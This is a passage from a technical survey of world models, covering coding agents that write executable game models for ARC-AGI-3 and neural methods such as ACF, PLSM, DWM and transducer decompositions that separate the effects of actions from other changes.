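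OneLife is the best of these, but it still picks the wrong state four times out of five. It does better at comparing plans, and in three scenarios it correctly predicted which of two plans would work better, including plans of more than 30 steps. In one scenario, the player can fight two zombies immediately or make a sword first. Making the sword raises the damage per second from 1.0 to 2.0 in the real game. OneLife predicted 1.67 without the sword and 2.03 with it, so it ranked the plans correctly but greatly underestimated the sword's advantage.

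### Replaying the record in ARC-AGI-3

PoE-World and OneLife use language models for small, separate writing tasks. Newer coding agents can run and revise a whole program over many hours. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (May 2026) tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions, where a player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. The score, relative human action efficiency, depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. Experimenting in the real game therefore lowers the score, while experimenting inside a world model does not.

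Rodionov gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex empty templates for a transition function, a renderer that draws the predicted screen, and a planner. Codex filled them in as it played. His prompts told Codex to do three further things:

- run a verifier after every change, to check that the program reproduces all the observations so far;
- rewrite the program regularly, replacing special cases with simpler general rules;
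- carry out plans through a helper program that compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference.

With GPT-5.5, the system solved 15 of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. Seven of GPT-5.5's ten unsolved games ended early because of service failures or usage limits, so the system might otherwise have solved a few more. Results also varied a lot, and on one game GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and then keeps refining it. A program that passes every replay test could make this worse, because the agent then has little reason to look for alternatives.

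### Does the agent need a program?

The May system did well, but it combined several ideas, and nobody knew which of them helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) separated their effects by comparing four versions of a simpler agent. The first was only required to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth added fixed templates and the verifier. All four could write and run Python at any time. Each version played the same 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort.

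| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

On its own, having to maintain a program lowered the mean score in three of the four settings, by up to 7.69 points. Simplification raised the score in every setting except the weakest. The full version with verification always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. A better language model or more reasoning effort often made more difference than any of these changes.

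The small gaps between average scores don't mean much. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verified version scored 4.76 on a game where it got between 47.62 and 100 in the other settings. One failure like that can move an average over 25 games by three or four points, which is more than the gap between the verified version and text alone in the last row. The verified version also differs from the simplified one in two ways, so its lead could come from the fixed templates as much as from the replay test.

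Rodionov then ran updated text and verified versions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort setting, both completed all 183 levels. The text version took 10,111 actions and the verified version 7,758, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. At the next-highest effort setting, the verified version still completed every level, while the text version left five unsolved. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the public games, so their training data may include material about the games.

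These results weaken the argument that agents need programs to perform well. They have less bearing on the argument that programs are easier to check, because the score doesn't measure whether a person could find a mistake in the agent's model. A verifier can replay 1,000 recorded actions through a program and compare every cell of the 64 × 64 screen, which it can't do with a page of prose. It also prints a warning if the agent patches a screen that its rules can't explain, so those gaps are easy to see.

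In the July study, however, nothing forced Codex to choose its moves with the program it had written. The instructions told the verified version to use its planner, but the controller didn't check whether it did. The program's predictions are exactly those its code specifies, but the agent may have expected something else when it moved. Knowing what the agent expects would require a system that uses the program to choose every move.

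### By action, by object or by event?

World models written as programs can be split by action, but most published examples aren't. In PoE-World, which comes closest, all three sample programs that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print begin by testing the action. One makes the player jump if the action is FIRE and the player is touching a platform. But PoE-World first sorts programs by type of object, so all three functions are named "alter_player_objects", and the action is only a condition inside a program about the player.

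Another of the three programs moves the player along with a conveyor belt if the player is touching it and the action is NOOP (no operation). The belt's effect is part of the natural dynamics, but ActionSynthesizer has to tie every effect to an action, so it tied this one to NOOP. The program does not cover what the belt does when the player walks or jumps.

Two of the six sample laws from OneLife depend on the action, one for mining stone and one for making a stone pickaxe. The mining law covers only one use of "Do". The other four laws describe zombies chasing the player, skeletons moving, skeletons standing still and the player's health recovering. The researchers chose which laws to print, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is in the full models.

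In the verified ARC-AGI-3 agent, one function receives the state and the action and returns the next state. Codex could give each action its own branch in that function, but the simplification prompts instruct it to use shared rules in place of case-by-case behavior. In the room, that would turn the four move rules into a single rule with the direction as a parameter. The program would be shorter and probably easier to check, but it would no longer have one module per action.

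Grouping code by event can save space in the same way. PoE-World has a program for what happens when the player touches a skull, and that program applies however the player reached the skull. A strict split by action would have to repeat it under LEFT, RIGHT, FIRE and every other action that can end in a collision. However, a reader who searches the code for LEFT won't find that moving left can kill the player.

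## The case for separating action effects inside a neural network

Somebody has to define a door, as a predicate or as an entry in a list of objects, before a rule or program can describe one. Neural networks can learn from images without such definitions, and several research groups have trained them to separate the effects of actions from everything else that happens. This training requires recorded images labelled with actions, but no predicates or code, because the network learns by comparing what follows an action with what happens otherwise.

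Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues explain the idea with a desk lamp that has two switches. One turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes the light between warm and cold. Occasionally the lamp makes either change by itself. Someone who had never seen a lamp could press the first switch many times, leave the lamp alone just as often, and notice that only the brightness behaves differently between the two cases. The same comparison with the second switch would single out the color, so they wouldn't need to be told beforehand that lamps have a power state and a color.

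The effect of an action can also be easier to learn than the world as a whole. A sailor can't predict the next gust of wind, but knows fairly well how turning the rudder would change the boat's course. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take in what actually happened and predict what would have happened after a different action. When the environment's own behavior is harder to predict than the effects of actions, these models are easier to learn than ordinary world models, and agents that use them learn better behavior.

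### Comparing each action with doing nothing

The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues is called Action-Controllable Factorization, or ACF. An encoder turns each image $x$ into a latent state $z$ of $K$ numbers. Each of these numbers has its own energy function $E_i(z'_i, a, z)$, a small network that gives high scores to likely values of number $i$ at the next step. The scores add up to a prediction:

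$$T(z' \mid z, a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} E_i(z'_i, a, z)\Big).$$

Predicting each number separately isn't enough to give the door and the lamp a number each. An encoder could store mixtures of the two, and in some cases it would predict exactly as well. ACF therefore also compares every action $a$ with the null action $a_0$. For each possible next image, it estimates how many times more likely that image is after the action than after doing nothing:

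$$r_a = \frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)}.$$

Two unknowns cancel in this ratio. The first is how the world's variables turn into pixels. This mapping multiplies the probability density of each next image by a factor that depends on how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around that image. The factor is the same whichever action led to the image, so dividing removes it. This assumes that the mapping is smooth and that no two states produce the same image.

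The variables that the action doesn't affect cancel too, because they behave the same way in the numerator and the denominator. If the action affects a single variable $s_j$, the ratio reduces to

$$r_a = \frac{T(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}.$$

Suppose the door in the room sometimes sticks, so toggling it with the key opens it with probability 0.9. If the robot does nothing, a draft opens it with probability 0.05. The door starts closed and the lamp starts off.

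| Next state | Toggle door | Do nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, lamp off | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 18 |
| Door open, lamp on | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 18 |
| Door closed, lamp off | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.105 |
| Door closed, lamp on | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.105 |

The ratio depends on the door but not on the lamp. In ACF, its logarithm is the sum of the differences $E_i(z'_i, a, z) - E_i(z'_i, a_0, z)$. An encoder needs only one nonzero difference to produce the right ratio if it gives the door its own number, but at least two if it mixes the door with the lamp.

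ACF trains the encoder and the energy functions with four losses:

- The ratio loss uses the log ratio to tell transitions that followed a given action from transitions that followed other actions.
- The forward loss asks for the true next latent state out of a batch of 128.
- The inverse loss asks which action came between two latent states.
- The policy loss estimates how often the agent that collected the data chose each action in each state, so that the other losses can correct for its habits.

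None of these requires the network to reconstruct the image. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the learned variables match the true ones under certain conditions, one of which is that each action changes only one learned variable. They conjecture that the ratio loss causes this, since each action is easiest to recognize from a variable that no other action changes.

### How well ACF recovers the variables

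Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on four small worlds, each with 150,000 transitions drawn as 32 × 32 pixel images. In Grid2D, a point moves in four directions. In FourRooms, an agent turns and walks through a building. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a five-by-five grid. In DoorKey, an agent needs a key to open a door.

Each latent state was scored by training a separate small network to predict each true variable from each latent number, then matching each true variable with the latent number that predicted it best. The table shows the average accuracy of the matched pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing from the other true variables. GCL is a general contrastive method, DMS penalizes models in which actions affect many variables, and Markov uses forward and inverse losses that aren't meant to separate anything.

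| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

ACF's lead is largest in FourRooms, where the effect of an action depends on which way the agent faces. Walking forward changes the horizontal position of an agent facing east and the vertical position of an agent facing north. ACF can handle this because its energies take the current state as an input.

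In DoorKey, ACF recovers only about half of what it should, and it also mixes variables. The highest score for a mismatched pair, which should be near 0, averages 0.709 for ACF and between 0.310 and 0.517 for the other methods. These figures vary a lot between training runs, but they suggest that at least one latent number carries much information about a variable that another should represent, so it would be a mistake to interpret that number as only one variable.

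Part of the difficulty is that the door's position changes between episodes but no action can change it, so nothing in ACF's method pushes it to represent that position as a separate number. In an earlier version of the paper, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues report that ACF did not identify the door's vertical coordinate, and they argue that it doesn't need to because the agent can't control it. But the precondition for opening the door includes its position, so a readable module for "open" would need it.

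A further test on DoorKey removed one loss at a time. The full method scored 0.565 in this comparison. Without the forward loss the score fell to 0.199, but without the ratio loss it fell only to 0.508, which is within overlapping margins of error of the full method. This is surprising, since the ratio loss makes the comparison with doing nothing. The inverse loss may partly take its place, because working out which action occurred also means comparing actions, and it uses the same energies. Removing only the inverse loss also lowered the score only slightly, to 0.529. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues don't report a version without both losses, so it's hard to tell how much the comparison contributes.

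The conference version, published in 2026, adds a planning test in Taxi. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues froze each method's encoder, trained new prediction models on its latent states, and used these models with two standard planners to choose actions. Variables chosen by an expert gave the best results, and ACF's came second with both planners. One of the prediction models, which first identifies which variables depend on which, did clearly better with ACF's variables than with those of the other learned methods.

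GCL's latent states were slightly easier to predict than ACF's but worse for planning, perhaps because they had lost information the task requires. A low prediction error in latent space is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful.

One could assemble an action module from ACF by listing the action's effect set, which is the latent variables whose energies differ between the action and the null action. But each energy function would still be a network with 256 hidden units, and the variables have no names. To interpret a variable, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues vary it and look at the images that go with each value. In Taxi, this produces a row of images in which the passenger's position changes. So people still have to name the variables, but they can do it after training.

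ACF also requires an action's effect to appear at the next step. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues leave delayed effects, hidden objects and continuous commands to future work.

### Earlier methods based on what an agent can change

Researchers had used actions to find the variables of a world before ACF. In the method of *Independently Controllable Features* (2017), each latent feature has its own policy, a way of choosing actions, and training pushes the policy to change that feature and no other. A second loss makes sure that the features together contain enough information to reconstruct the image. The measure of success is the feature's selectivity, which the survey *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) also writes out. With $f_k$ for feature $k$ before the action and $f'_k$ for the same feature afterwards, it is essentially

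$$\text{sel}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f'_k - f_k|}{\sum_j |f'_j - f_j|}\right].$$

A policy's selectivity is 1 if it changes only its own feature. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) describes a variant that rewards a policy only for increasing its feature, which also gives the feature a direction. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) replaces the fixed list of features with a network that generates factors for the current scene, so a room with a light switch can have a factor that other rooms lack.

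Selectivity counts every change, whether or not the agent caused it. If the lamp flips while the robot toggles the door, and both features change by the same amount, the door's selectivity for that step drops from 1 to 0.5. ACF avoids this problem because the lamp flips just as often when the robot does nothing. According to Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, the 2018 method assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and it had only limited success at matching the coordinates of a two-dimensional grid.

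DMS, the method that scored 0.000 in FourRooms, comes from *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021). It assumes that objects rarely interact and that actions usually affect only a few of them. A network learns to compress and reconstruct images while also learning a graph, and training penalizes the graph's arrows, which run from actions and current variables to the variables they influence at the next step.

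For example, suppose the door and the lamp are each 0 or 1, and a network stores their sum and their difference. Toggling the door changes both numbers, so "toggle door" needs two arrows. A network that stores the door and the lamp separately needs only one. Both networks can predict equally well, but the penalty favors the second because it needs fewer arrows.

The 2021 tests used only synthetic data. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to cases where the penalty separates only some of the variables. FourRooms is difficult for DMS because the graph is the same in every state. Walking forward can change either coordinate, depending on which way the agent faces, so the graph must contain an arrow from that action to each coordinate, even though only one applies at a time.

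### One matrix per action

*Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) gives each action its own module. The module for action $a$ is a matrix $g_a$ that rotates the latent state, so $z' = g_a z$. The encoder and decoder are neural networks, but only the matrix represents the action's effect.

In four dimensions there are six planes in which to rotate, one for each pair of dimensions, so six angles describe an action. If all six differ from zero, the action mixes every dimension and the angles are hard to interpret. Quessard and colleagues therefore add a penalty on every angle except the largest:

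$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \sum_a \sum_{(i,j) \neq (\alpha,\beta)} |\theta^a_{i,j}|^2,$$

where $\theta^a_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the largest angle of action $a$.

The method was tested on images of a ball on a ten-by-ten grid without edges, where a ball that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. After training, "up" and "down" rotate the plane of dimensions 1 and 4 by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and "left" and "right" do the same to the plane of dimensions 2 and 3. Ten turns of 36 degrees make a full circle, just as ten steps up return the ball to its starting point. The module for "up" is easy to read because it consists of one plane and one angle. Without the penalty, the network still learned that the world wraps around, but the rotations were much harder to interpret.

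A second test had eight actions. Six turned a teapot by 72 degrees around one of three axes, and two changed the background color. The network learned from a single sequence of 1,000 random actions. It used three dimensions for the turns and two others for the color, although the data didn't label the two kinds of action as different. The turns share dimensions because rotations in space can't be separated by axis.

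The matrices also improved predictions over many steps. On a five-by-five grid, errors grew quickly in an ordinary network that decoded and re-encoded the image at each step, more slowly with rotation matrices, and most slowly with the penalty.

Most worlds don't have this much symmetry. In the room, moving east takes the robot from the fourth column to the fifth, but a robot already in the fifth column stays there because of the wall, so two different states lead to the same state. A rotation can't do that because it keeps different points apart. Quessard and colleagues chose worlds without walls, and they describe their results as a proof of principle.

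*Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) loosens the restriction with a model that learns a small set of matrices without assuming that they act the same way in every state. The test environments were still simple, except for DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze environment where early results on video prediction were promising.

### Making an action's effect depend less on the state

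A readable rule has a short list of effects and a short precondition. ACF and DMS favor short lists of effects. The Parsimonious Latent Space Model (PLSM), from *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, 2024), does something closer to shortening the precondition.

PLSM predicts the change in the latent state, but the part of the network that makes this prediction never sees the latent state itself. It sees only the action and a summary $h$, which a second network computes from the state and the action. Training minimizes

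$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z' - (z + d(h, a)) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h \rVert^2,$$

where $z'$ is the true next latent state, $d(h, a)$ is the predicted change and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $h$ is zero everywhere, an action makes the same change in every state. The penalty allows exceptions but makes them costly. In the room, "move east" could add the same vector to the latent state everywhere, and $h$ would only need to report whether there is a wall in the way.

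Saanum and colleagues illustrate this with a heart that moves around a square with walls and has nine possible actions, including staying put. PLSM's predicted changes formed nine clusters, while an unrestricted network's did not.

Saanum and colleagues also found that PLSM predicted more accurately over long horizons than the same model without the penalty on five of six datasets. With nine movable objects that can block one another, its predictions were close to perfect even ten steps ahead. PLSM improved planning in four of five robot control tasks, and it raised a learning algorithm's average score on 26 Atari games from 61.5% to 67.1% of human performance, although scores in some games fell.

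There is some evidence that $h$ works like a precondition. Saanum and colleagues could read the positions, sizes and orientations of objects from the full latent state, but mostly not from $h$. When the action moved one particular object, however, $h$ contained more information about that object than about objects on average.

Pong was the exception among the six datasets. In that game, the opponent's paddle moves regardless of what the agent does. PLSM tends to leave out anything that the actions don't explain, even if it matters for the task. Saanum and colleagues therefore exempted half of the latent state from the penalty, and this version did best on both Atari games in the comparison. A network like this needs some part of its state to represent changes that the agent doesn't cause.

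### Splitting the prediction into two parts

Zhang and colleagues, who divide change into a world effect and an action effect, use training to create such a place. Their method, DWM, adds a second output to an existing world model. In the main tests, the existing model is LeWM, which predicts the next latent state from the last few latent states and actions.

1. The model summarizes the recent latent states and actions, including the current action, in a vector $r$.
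2. The original output layers turn $r$ into the full prediction $\hat z$.
3. The additional layers, called the world head, turn $r$ into the world part $\hat z^{w}$.
4. The action part is whatever remains, $\hat z^{a} = \hat z - \hat z^{w}$.

Without further training signals, the world head could output anything, so Zhang and colleagues add two losses to the model's usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} + \lambda_{\text{wc}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{wc}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}.$$

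The world-contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wc}}$ trains the world head to give nearly the same output when the current action is replaced with one from another example and the history stays the same. It also trains the head to give different outputs for different histories. The orthogonality loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = |\cos(\hat z^{w}, \hat z^{a})|$ is lowest when the world part $\hat z^{w}$ and the action part $\hat z^{a}$ are at right angles. This discourages the action part from repeating what the world part already contains.

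To test the method, Zhang and colleagues added an outside force to three standard tasks. In PushT-W, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal while the block slides under gravity. In Reacher-W, gravity pulls on a robot arm, and in TwoRoom-W the agent drifts steadily as it walks. The table gives the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded.

| Task | LeWM, no outside force | LeWM | LeWM with PLSM's penalty | LeWM with DWM |
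|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT-W | 94.0 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 44.0 |
| Reacher-W | 82.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| TwoRoom-W | 94.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 76.7 |

DWM raised the success rate by an average of 13.1 percentage points, but in all three tasks it recovered less than half of the drop caused by the outside force. PLSM's penalty made little difference, which is consistent with its trouble with Pong. Each figure is an average over three runs of the planner, so the table doesn't show how much results would vary if Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks.

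To test whether LeWM had seen too few examples of the block sliding by itself, Zhang and colleagues retrained it on PushT-W data in which 30% of the frames showed the null action. It succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 32% before. They conclude that the problem is the training objective, not a lack of data. That is plausible, although they report this check for only one task and one proportion of null actions.

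Both new losses seem to help. On PushT-W, removing the orthogonality loss lowered success from 44% to 40%, and weakening the world-contrastive loss to a third of its strength lowered it to 36%. But the drop to 40% is a difference of two out of 50 start and goal positions, so it may be due to chance.

DWM also helped in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues added it to another world model, DINO-WM, success rose by an average of 10.2 points. In a task where the agent catches a ball on a string, success rose from 36.8% to 42.8%. Prediction errors fell too. The reduction is easiest to interpret in Reacher-W, where error is measured in joint angles rather than in each model's own latent space. There, DWM reduced the error after 20 steps from 0.299 to 0.221 radians.

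### Does the world part predict what happens by itself?

Zhang and colleagues define the world effect as what would happen under the null action. To check the world head, they gave it the same history with many different actions. The variance of its output was only 0.2% to 1.1% of the variance of the full prediction, so the output barely depends on the action, as intended.

But a network that ignores the action could predict the average outcome over all actions instead of what happens when the agent does nothing. None of the three losses compares the world head's output with a recorded result of the null action, and the world-contrastive loss uses only shuffled actions.

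The orthogonality loss can even push the world part away from its definition. In an invented example, the latent state is two numbers. Doing nothing leads to (3, 1), and an action of strength $a$ leads to (3, 1 + $a$). By definition, the world part should be (3, 1), which leaves (0, $a$) for the action. These vectors are at right angles only if $a$ is zero, so the loss penalizes the correct split. If the world part is (3, 0) instead, the action part is (0, 1 + $a$), and the two are at right angles for every action. Training with this loss therefore favors the second split, even though that split attributes to the action a change of 1 that would have happened anyway.

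This could happen whenever the outside force and the actions push in the same directions, as in TwoRoom-W, where both the drift and the agent's steps move the agent across the floor. LeWM's latent states have 192 numbers and its training balances three losses, so the actual world head may be closer to the definition than the one in this example. An additional loss on null-action recordings would help constrain the world head, and Zhang and colleagues already had such recordings for PushT-W.

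Zhang and colleagues trained the model with one direction of gravity, then tested it with two others and compared the action parts. The cosine between the action parts averaged 0.9991, where 1 means they point the same way. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the action part doesn't depend on gravity. However, the cosine would also be close to 1 if every action part contained the same large component.

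Even if the world part were perfect, a single action part would still handle all actions. Given a push to the left, it outputs 192 unnamed numbers, but no separate part of the network describes pushing left. Zhang and colleagues also discard the world head after training, so the planning model is an undivided network with the same structure as LeWM. They use the split to train a better predictor, and the final model contains nothing a person can read.

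### Subtracting one prediction from another

An action's effect can also be computed from an ordinary world model, without special training, by subtracting the predicted outcome of one action from that of another. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this difference to answer questions about single events. Suppose a boat took one heading while an unknown current carried it off course. To estimate where another heading would have taken it, the method starts from where the boat actually ended up and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. The observed position already includes the drift, so the estimate doesn't require knowing the current. This works well over short steps, because the current hardly changes the heading's effect.

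This can fail if chance and the action interact more strongly. *WhatIf* (2026) gives an example with two models, and the same problem arises with a coin. Suppose a coin lands at random in two worlds, and the action then turns it over in one world but does nothing to it in the other. Heads comes up half the time in both worlds, with or without the action, so records of what happened would show no difference between them. ACF's log ratio would be zero in both, and its module would represent the action as having no effect.

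This makes no difference for planning, since the agent can't improve its chances either way, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the action caused a particular accident.

Subtraction also depends on how strongly the model responds to actions. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) examines this in a model of the same general type as LeWM, trained on a two-dimensional simulation. The simulated environment itself dampened the effects of actions, and many of the remaining differences didn't show up in the images. Even where a difference was visible, the model predicted too weak an effect. The test covered only one short-horizon setting and didn't check whether the predicted effects pointed in the right direction. In such a model, the difference between two predictions accurately shows the effect the model predicts for an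 action, but understates the action's actual effect.

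## The case for dividing by object or process instead

A robot's push slides a box, swings a door and does nothing to a wall. A module for "push" would therefore have to describe all three, and adding a trolley would mean extending it along with the modules for "pull" and "kick". Some researchers conclude that the reusable part of a world model is its description of the object acted on. How a box slides depends on its weight and on the floor, and the push is only an input to that process. A model divided this way also handles continuous commands easily, because the box's module accepts any force as a number, without sorting forces into types.

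However, adding a new action to a model divided by object requires changing the module of every object that the action can affect. Dividing by object saves the most work when all actions affect objects through a common channel, such as force, because a new action then needs only a description of the force it applies.

A network can find reusable processes without labels. In *Compete and Compose*, Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024) made modules compete on each example and trained only the winner, which encourages each module to specialize in one kind of process. Their system found recognizable processes in images and recombined them in new environments with different numbers of objects, where it needed less data than conventional fine-tuning.

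### Machines with inputs, outputs and memory

The most general theory of such splits comes from Boyd and colleagues. Their building block is the transducer, a machine that receives an input at each step, produces an output and updates a hidden memory. Its behavior is a set of probabilities,

$$T^{(y \mid x)}_{r \to r'} = \Pr(\text{output } y, \text{ next memory } r' \mid \text{input } x, \text{ memory } r).$$

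The lamp is a transducer with no input and two memory states, on and off. The door also has two memory states, and its inputs are the action, the robot's cell and whether the robot carries the key. A transition function is a transducer whose output shows its whole memory.

Suppose transducer $T$ turns $x$ into $y$, and transducer $U$, with memory $s$, turns $x$ and $y$ into $z$. Together they form a larger transducer whose memory is the pair $(r, s)$, and whose probabilities are the product

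$$V^{(yz \mid x)}_{rs \to r's'} = T^{(y \mid x)}_{r \to r'} \; U^{(z \mid xy)}_{s \to s'}.$$

Repeating this step builds any network in which information flows one way.

In the grid example of Boyd and colleagues, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid $W$ cells wide. One transducer tracks the column $r$:

$$r' = \begin{cases} \min(r + 1,\, W - 1) & \text{if the action is right} \\ \max(r - 1,\, 0) & \text{if the action is left} \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

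If the grid is three cells wide, the columns are 0, 1 and 2. An agent in column 1 that moves right reaches column 2, and moving right again leaves it there because of the edge. Moving up or down never changes the column. Another transducer tracks the row in the same way, and a third receives both positions and computes the reward. On the robot's five-by-five floor, the column and row tables would have 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 entries each, while a single table for the cell would have 4 × 25 × 25 = 2,500.

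The example works because the grid has no inner walls. If a wall blocked movement to the right in one row only, the column's transducer would need the row as an input. If another wall blocked upward movement in one column, the row's transducer would need the column as well. Each transducer would then need the other's output. The theory doesn't allow such loops, so the two would have to merge into one module.

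### Taking a finished model apart

Usually nobody has the pieces in advance, and the task is to recover them from a single large model. Boyd and colleagues test whether a group of variables could be a module by measuring its intransducibility. For candidate inputs $X$, outputs $Y$ and memory $R$, this is

$$f = \sum_t I\big[R_{>t}, Y_{\geq t} \,;\, X_{<t}, Y_{<t}, R_{<t} \,\big|\, X_{\geq t}, R_t\big],$$

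where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one set of variables reveals about another. The formula asks how much the past reveals about the future when one already knows the present memory and all the inputs still to come. In a real transducer the memory carries everything relevant, so the answer is zero.

Suppose someone proposes a module for the door whose inputs are the actions and the robot's cell, but not the key. The past is then informative because it shows whether the robot has picked up the key, so intransducibility is above zero. If the key is added to the inputs, intransducibility falls to zero.

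The algorithm looks for the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that passes this test with all other visible variables as inputs. The remaining variables must also pass a version of the test on their own. The algorithm then removes the group as a module and repeats the search on the rest until it can't remove any more modules. Boyd and colleagues compare this to factoring a whole number, with intransducibility corresponding to the remainder.

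The paper illustrates the algorithm with an imaginary Mars rover that has motors, a heater, a camera and a solar-charged battery. The algorithm first separates out the camera image, together with the rover's position, because nothing else affects what the rover sees. It then groups the battery and the internal temperature into one module, since the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater needs power. That leaves the weather, which depends on neither the motors nor the heater.

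A tester could then leave out the modules a question doesn't involve. During the day, if the only goal is to reach a waypoint, the navigation module is enough. At night the rover stays still and has to keep warm, so the tester needs the weather and battery-temperature modules but not the navigation module.

If the memory is hidden, a related measure called acausality uses only inputs and outputs:

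$$AC = \sum_t I\big[Y_{<t} \,;\, X_{\geq t} \,\big|\, X_{<t}\big].$$

This quantity is above zero when past outputs help predict future inputs better than past inputs do alone. If the robot moves at random, its past positions don't help predict its future actions, so positions can be the output and actions the input. The reverse fails because the robot's latest action helps predict its next position.

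Boyd and colleagues cover only networks without feedback, which is a serious restriction for a theory about agents. Suppose the door sometimes sticks and the robot keeps trying until it opens. Whether the door has opened then helps predict the robot's next action, so acausality is above zero even though the door works as before. Data from random actions would avoid this problem, but most agents choose actions based on what they observe. Both measures also require probabilities over long histories, which may be impractical to estimate. Boyd and colleagues leave tests on trained world models to future work.

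### Objects that affect one another

Existing object-level models are less general but do learn from images. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, present one called FIOC-WM. It starts from features that a pretrained vision network extracts, and groups them into slots, with one slot for each object. Each object has changing properties $d$, such as position and speed, and constant ones $c$, such as color and mass. Leaving out random terms, object $i$ changes according to

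$$d'_i = f_{\text{self}}(d_i, c_i, a) + \sum_{j} f_{\text{inter}}(d_i, d_j, c_j),$$

where the sum covers only the objects that interact with $i$ at that moment. FIOC-WM estimates which pairs these are from the current state, so a robot arm and a kettle can interact at one step and not at the next.

The action $a$ appears in $f_{\text{self}}$ but not in $f_{\text{inter}}$. A motor command is meant to move the arm, which then moves the kettle in the same way whichever command put the arm in that position. But every object's $f_{\text{self}}$ receives the action, so under this equation a motor command could also move the kettle directly. A person checking the model would have to rule that out.

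FIOC-WM also uses interactions to plan. One part of its policy selects which objects should interact next, such as the arm and the kettle, then the kettle and the stove. Another part finds the actions that produce each interaction.

In Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, FIOC-WM succeeded 81% of the time. When Feng and colleagues replaced the changing set of interactions with one in which every object always affects every other, success fell to 63%. Removing the two-level policy lowered it further, to 58%, so a good part of the performance comes from how the agent uses the model. On objects with new properties in a simulated home, FIOC-WM succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 65% for TD-MPC2 and 62% for DreamerV3, which are both undivided models. In a simpler task with cubes and switches, TD-MPC2 did better, with 95% to FIOC-WM's 91%. FIOC-WM's interaction models work mainly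 for the kinds of object it was trained on.

### A hidden action for each moving thing

For videos without action labels, a common approach is to infer a latent action, a short code for the changes between two frames that can't be predicted from the first frame alone. Inferring one code for the whole scene gets difficult when many things move at once. If four cars can each make five maneuvers, there are 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations. The conference summary of *Factored Latent Action World Models* compares using one code to describing all the cars at an intersection with a single command.

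Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Latent Action World Models*, instead infer one latent action for each part of the scene. Their system, FLAM, works in four steps:

1. It divides the frame into a fixed number of slots.
2. For each slot, an inverse model compares the slot's next value with all the current slots and infers a latent action. A penalty limits how much information the latent action can carry, since it could otherwise just copy the next value.
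3. A forward model predicts the slot's next value from its latent action and all the current slots.
4. Another network combines the predicted slots into the next frame.

All slots share the same inverse and forward models. FLAM trains the slots together with these models, so it tends to separate things that move independently, even if they look alike.

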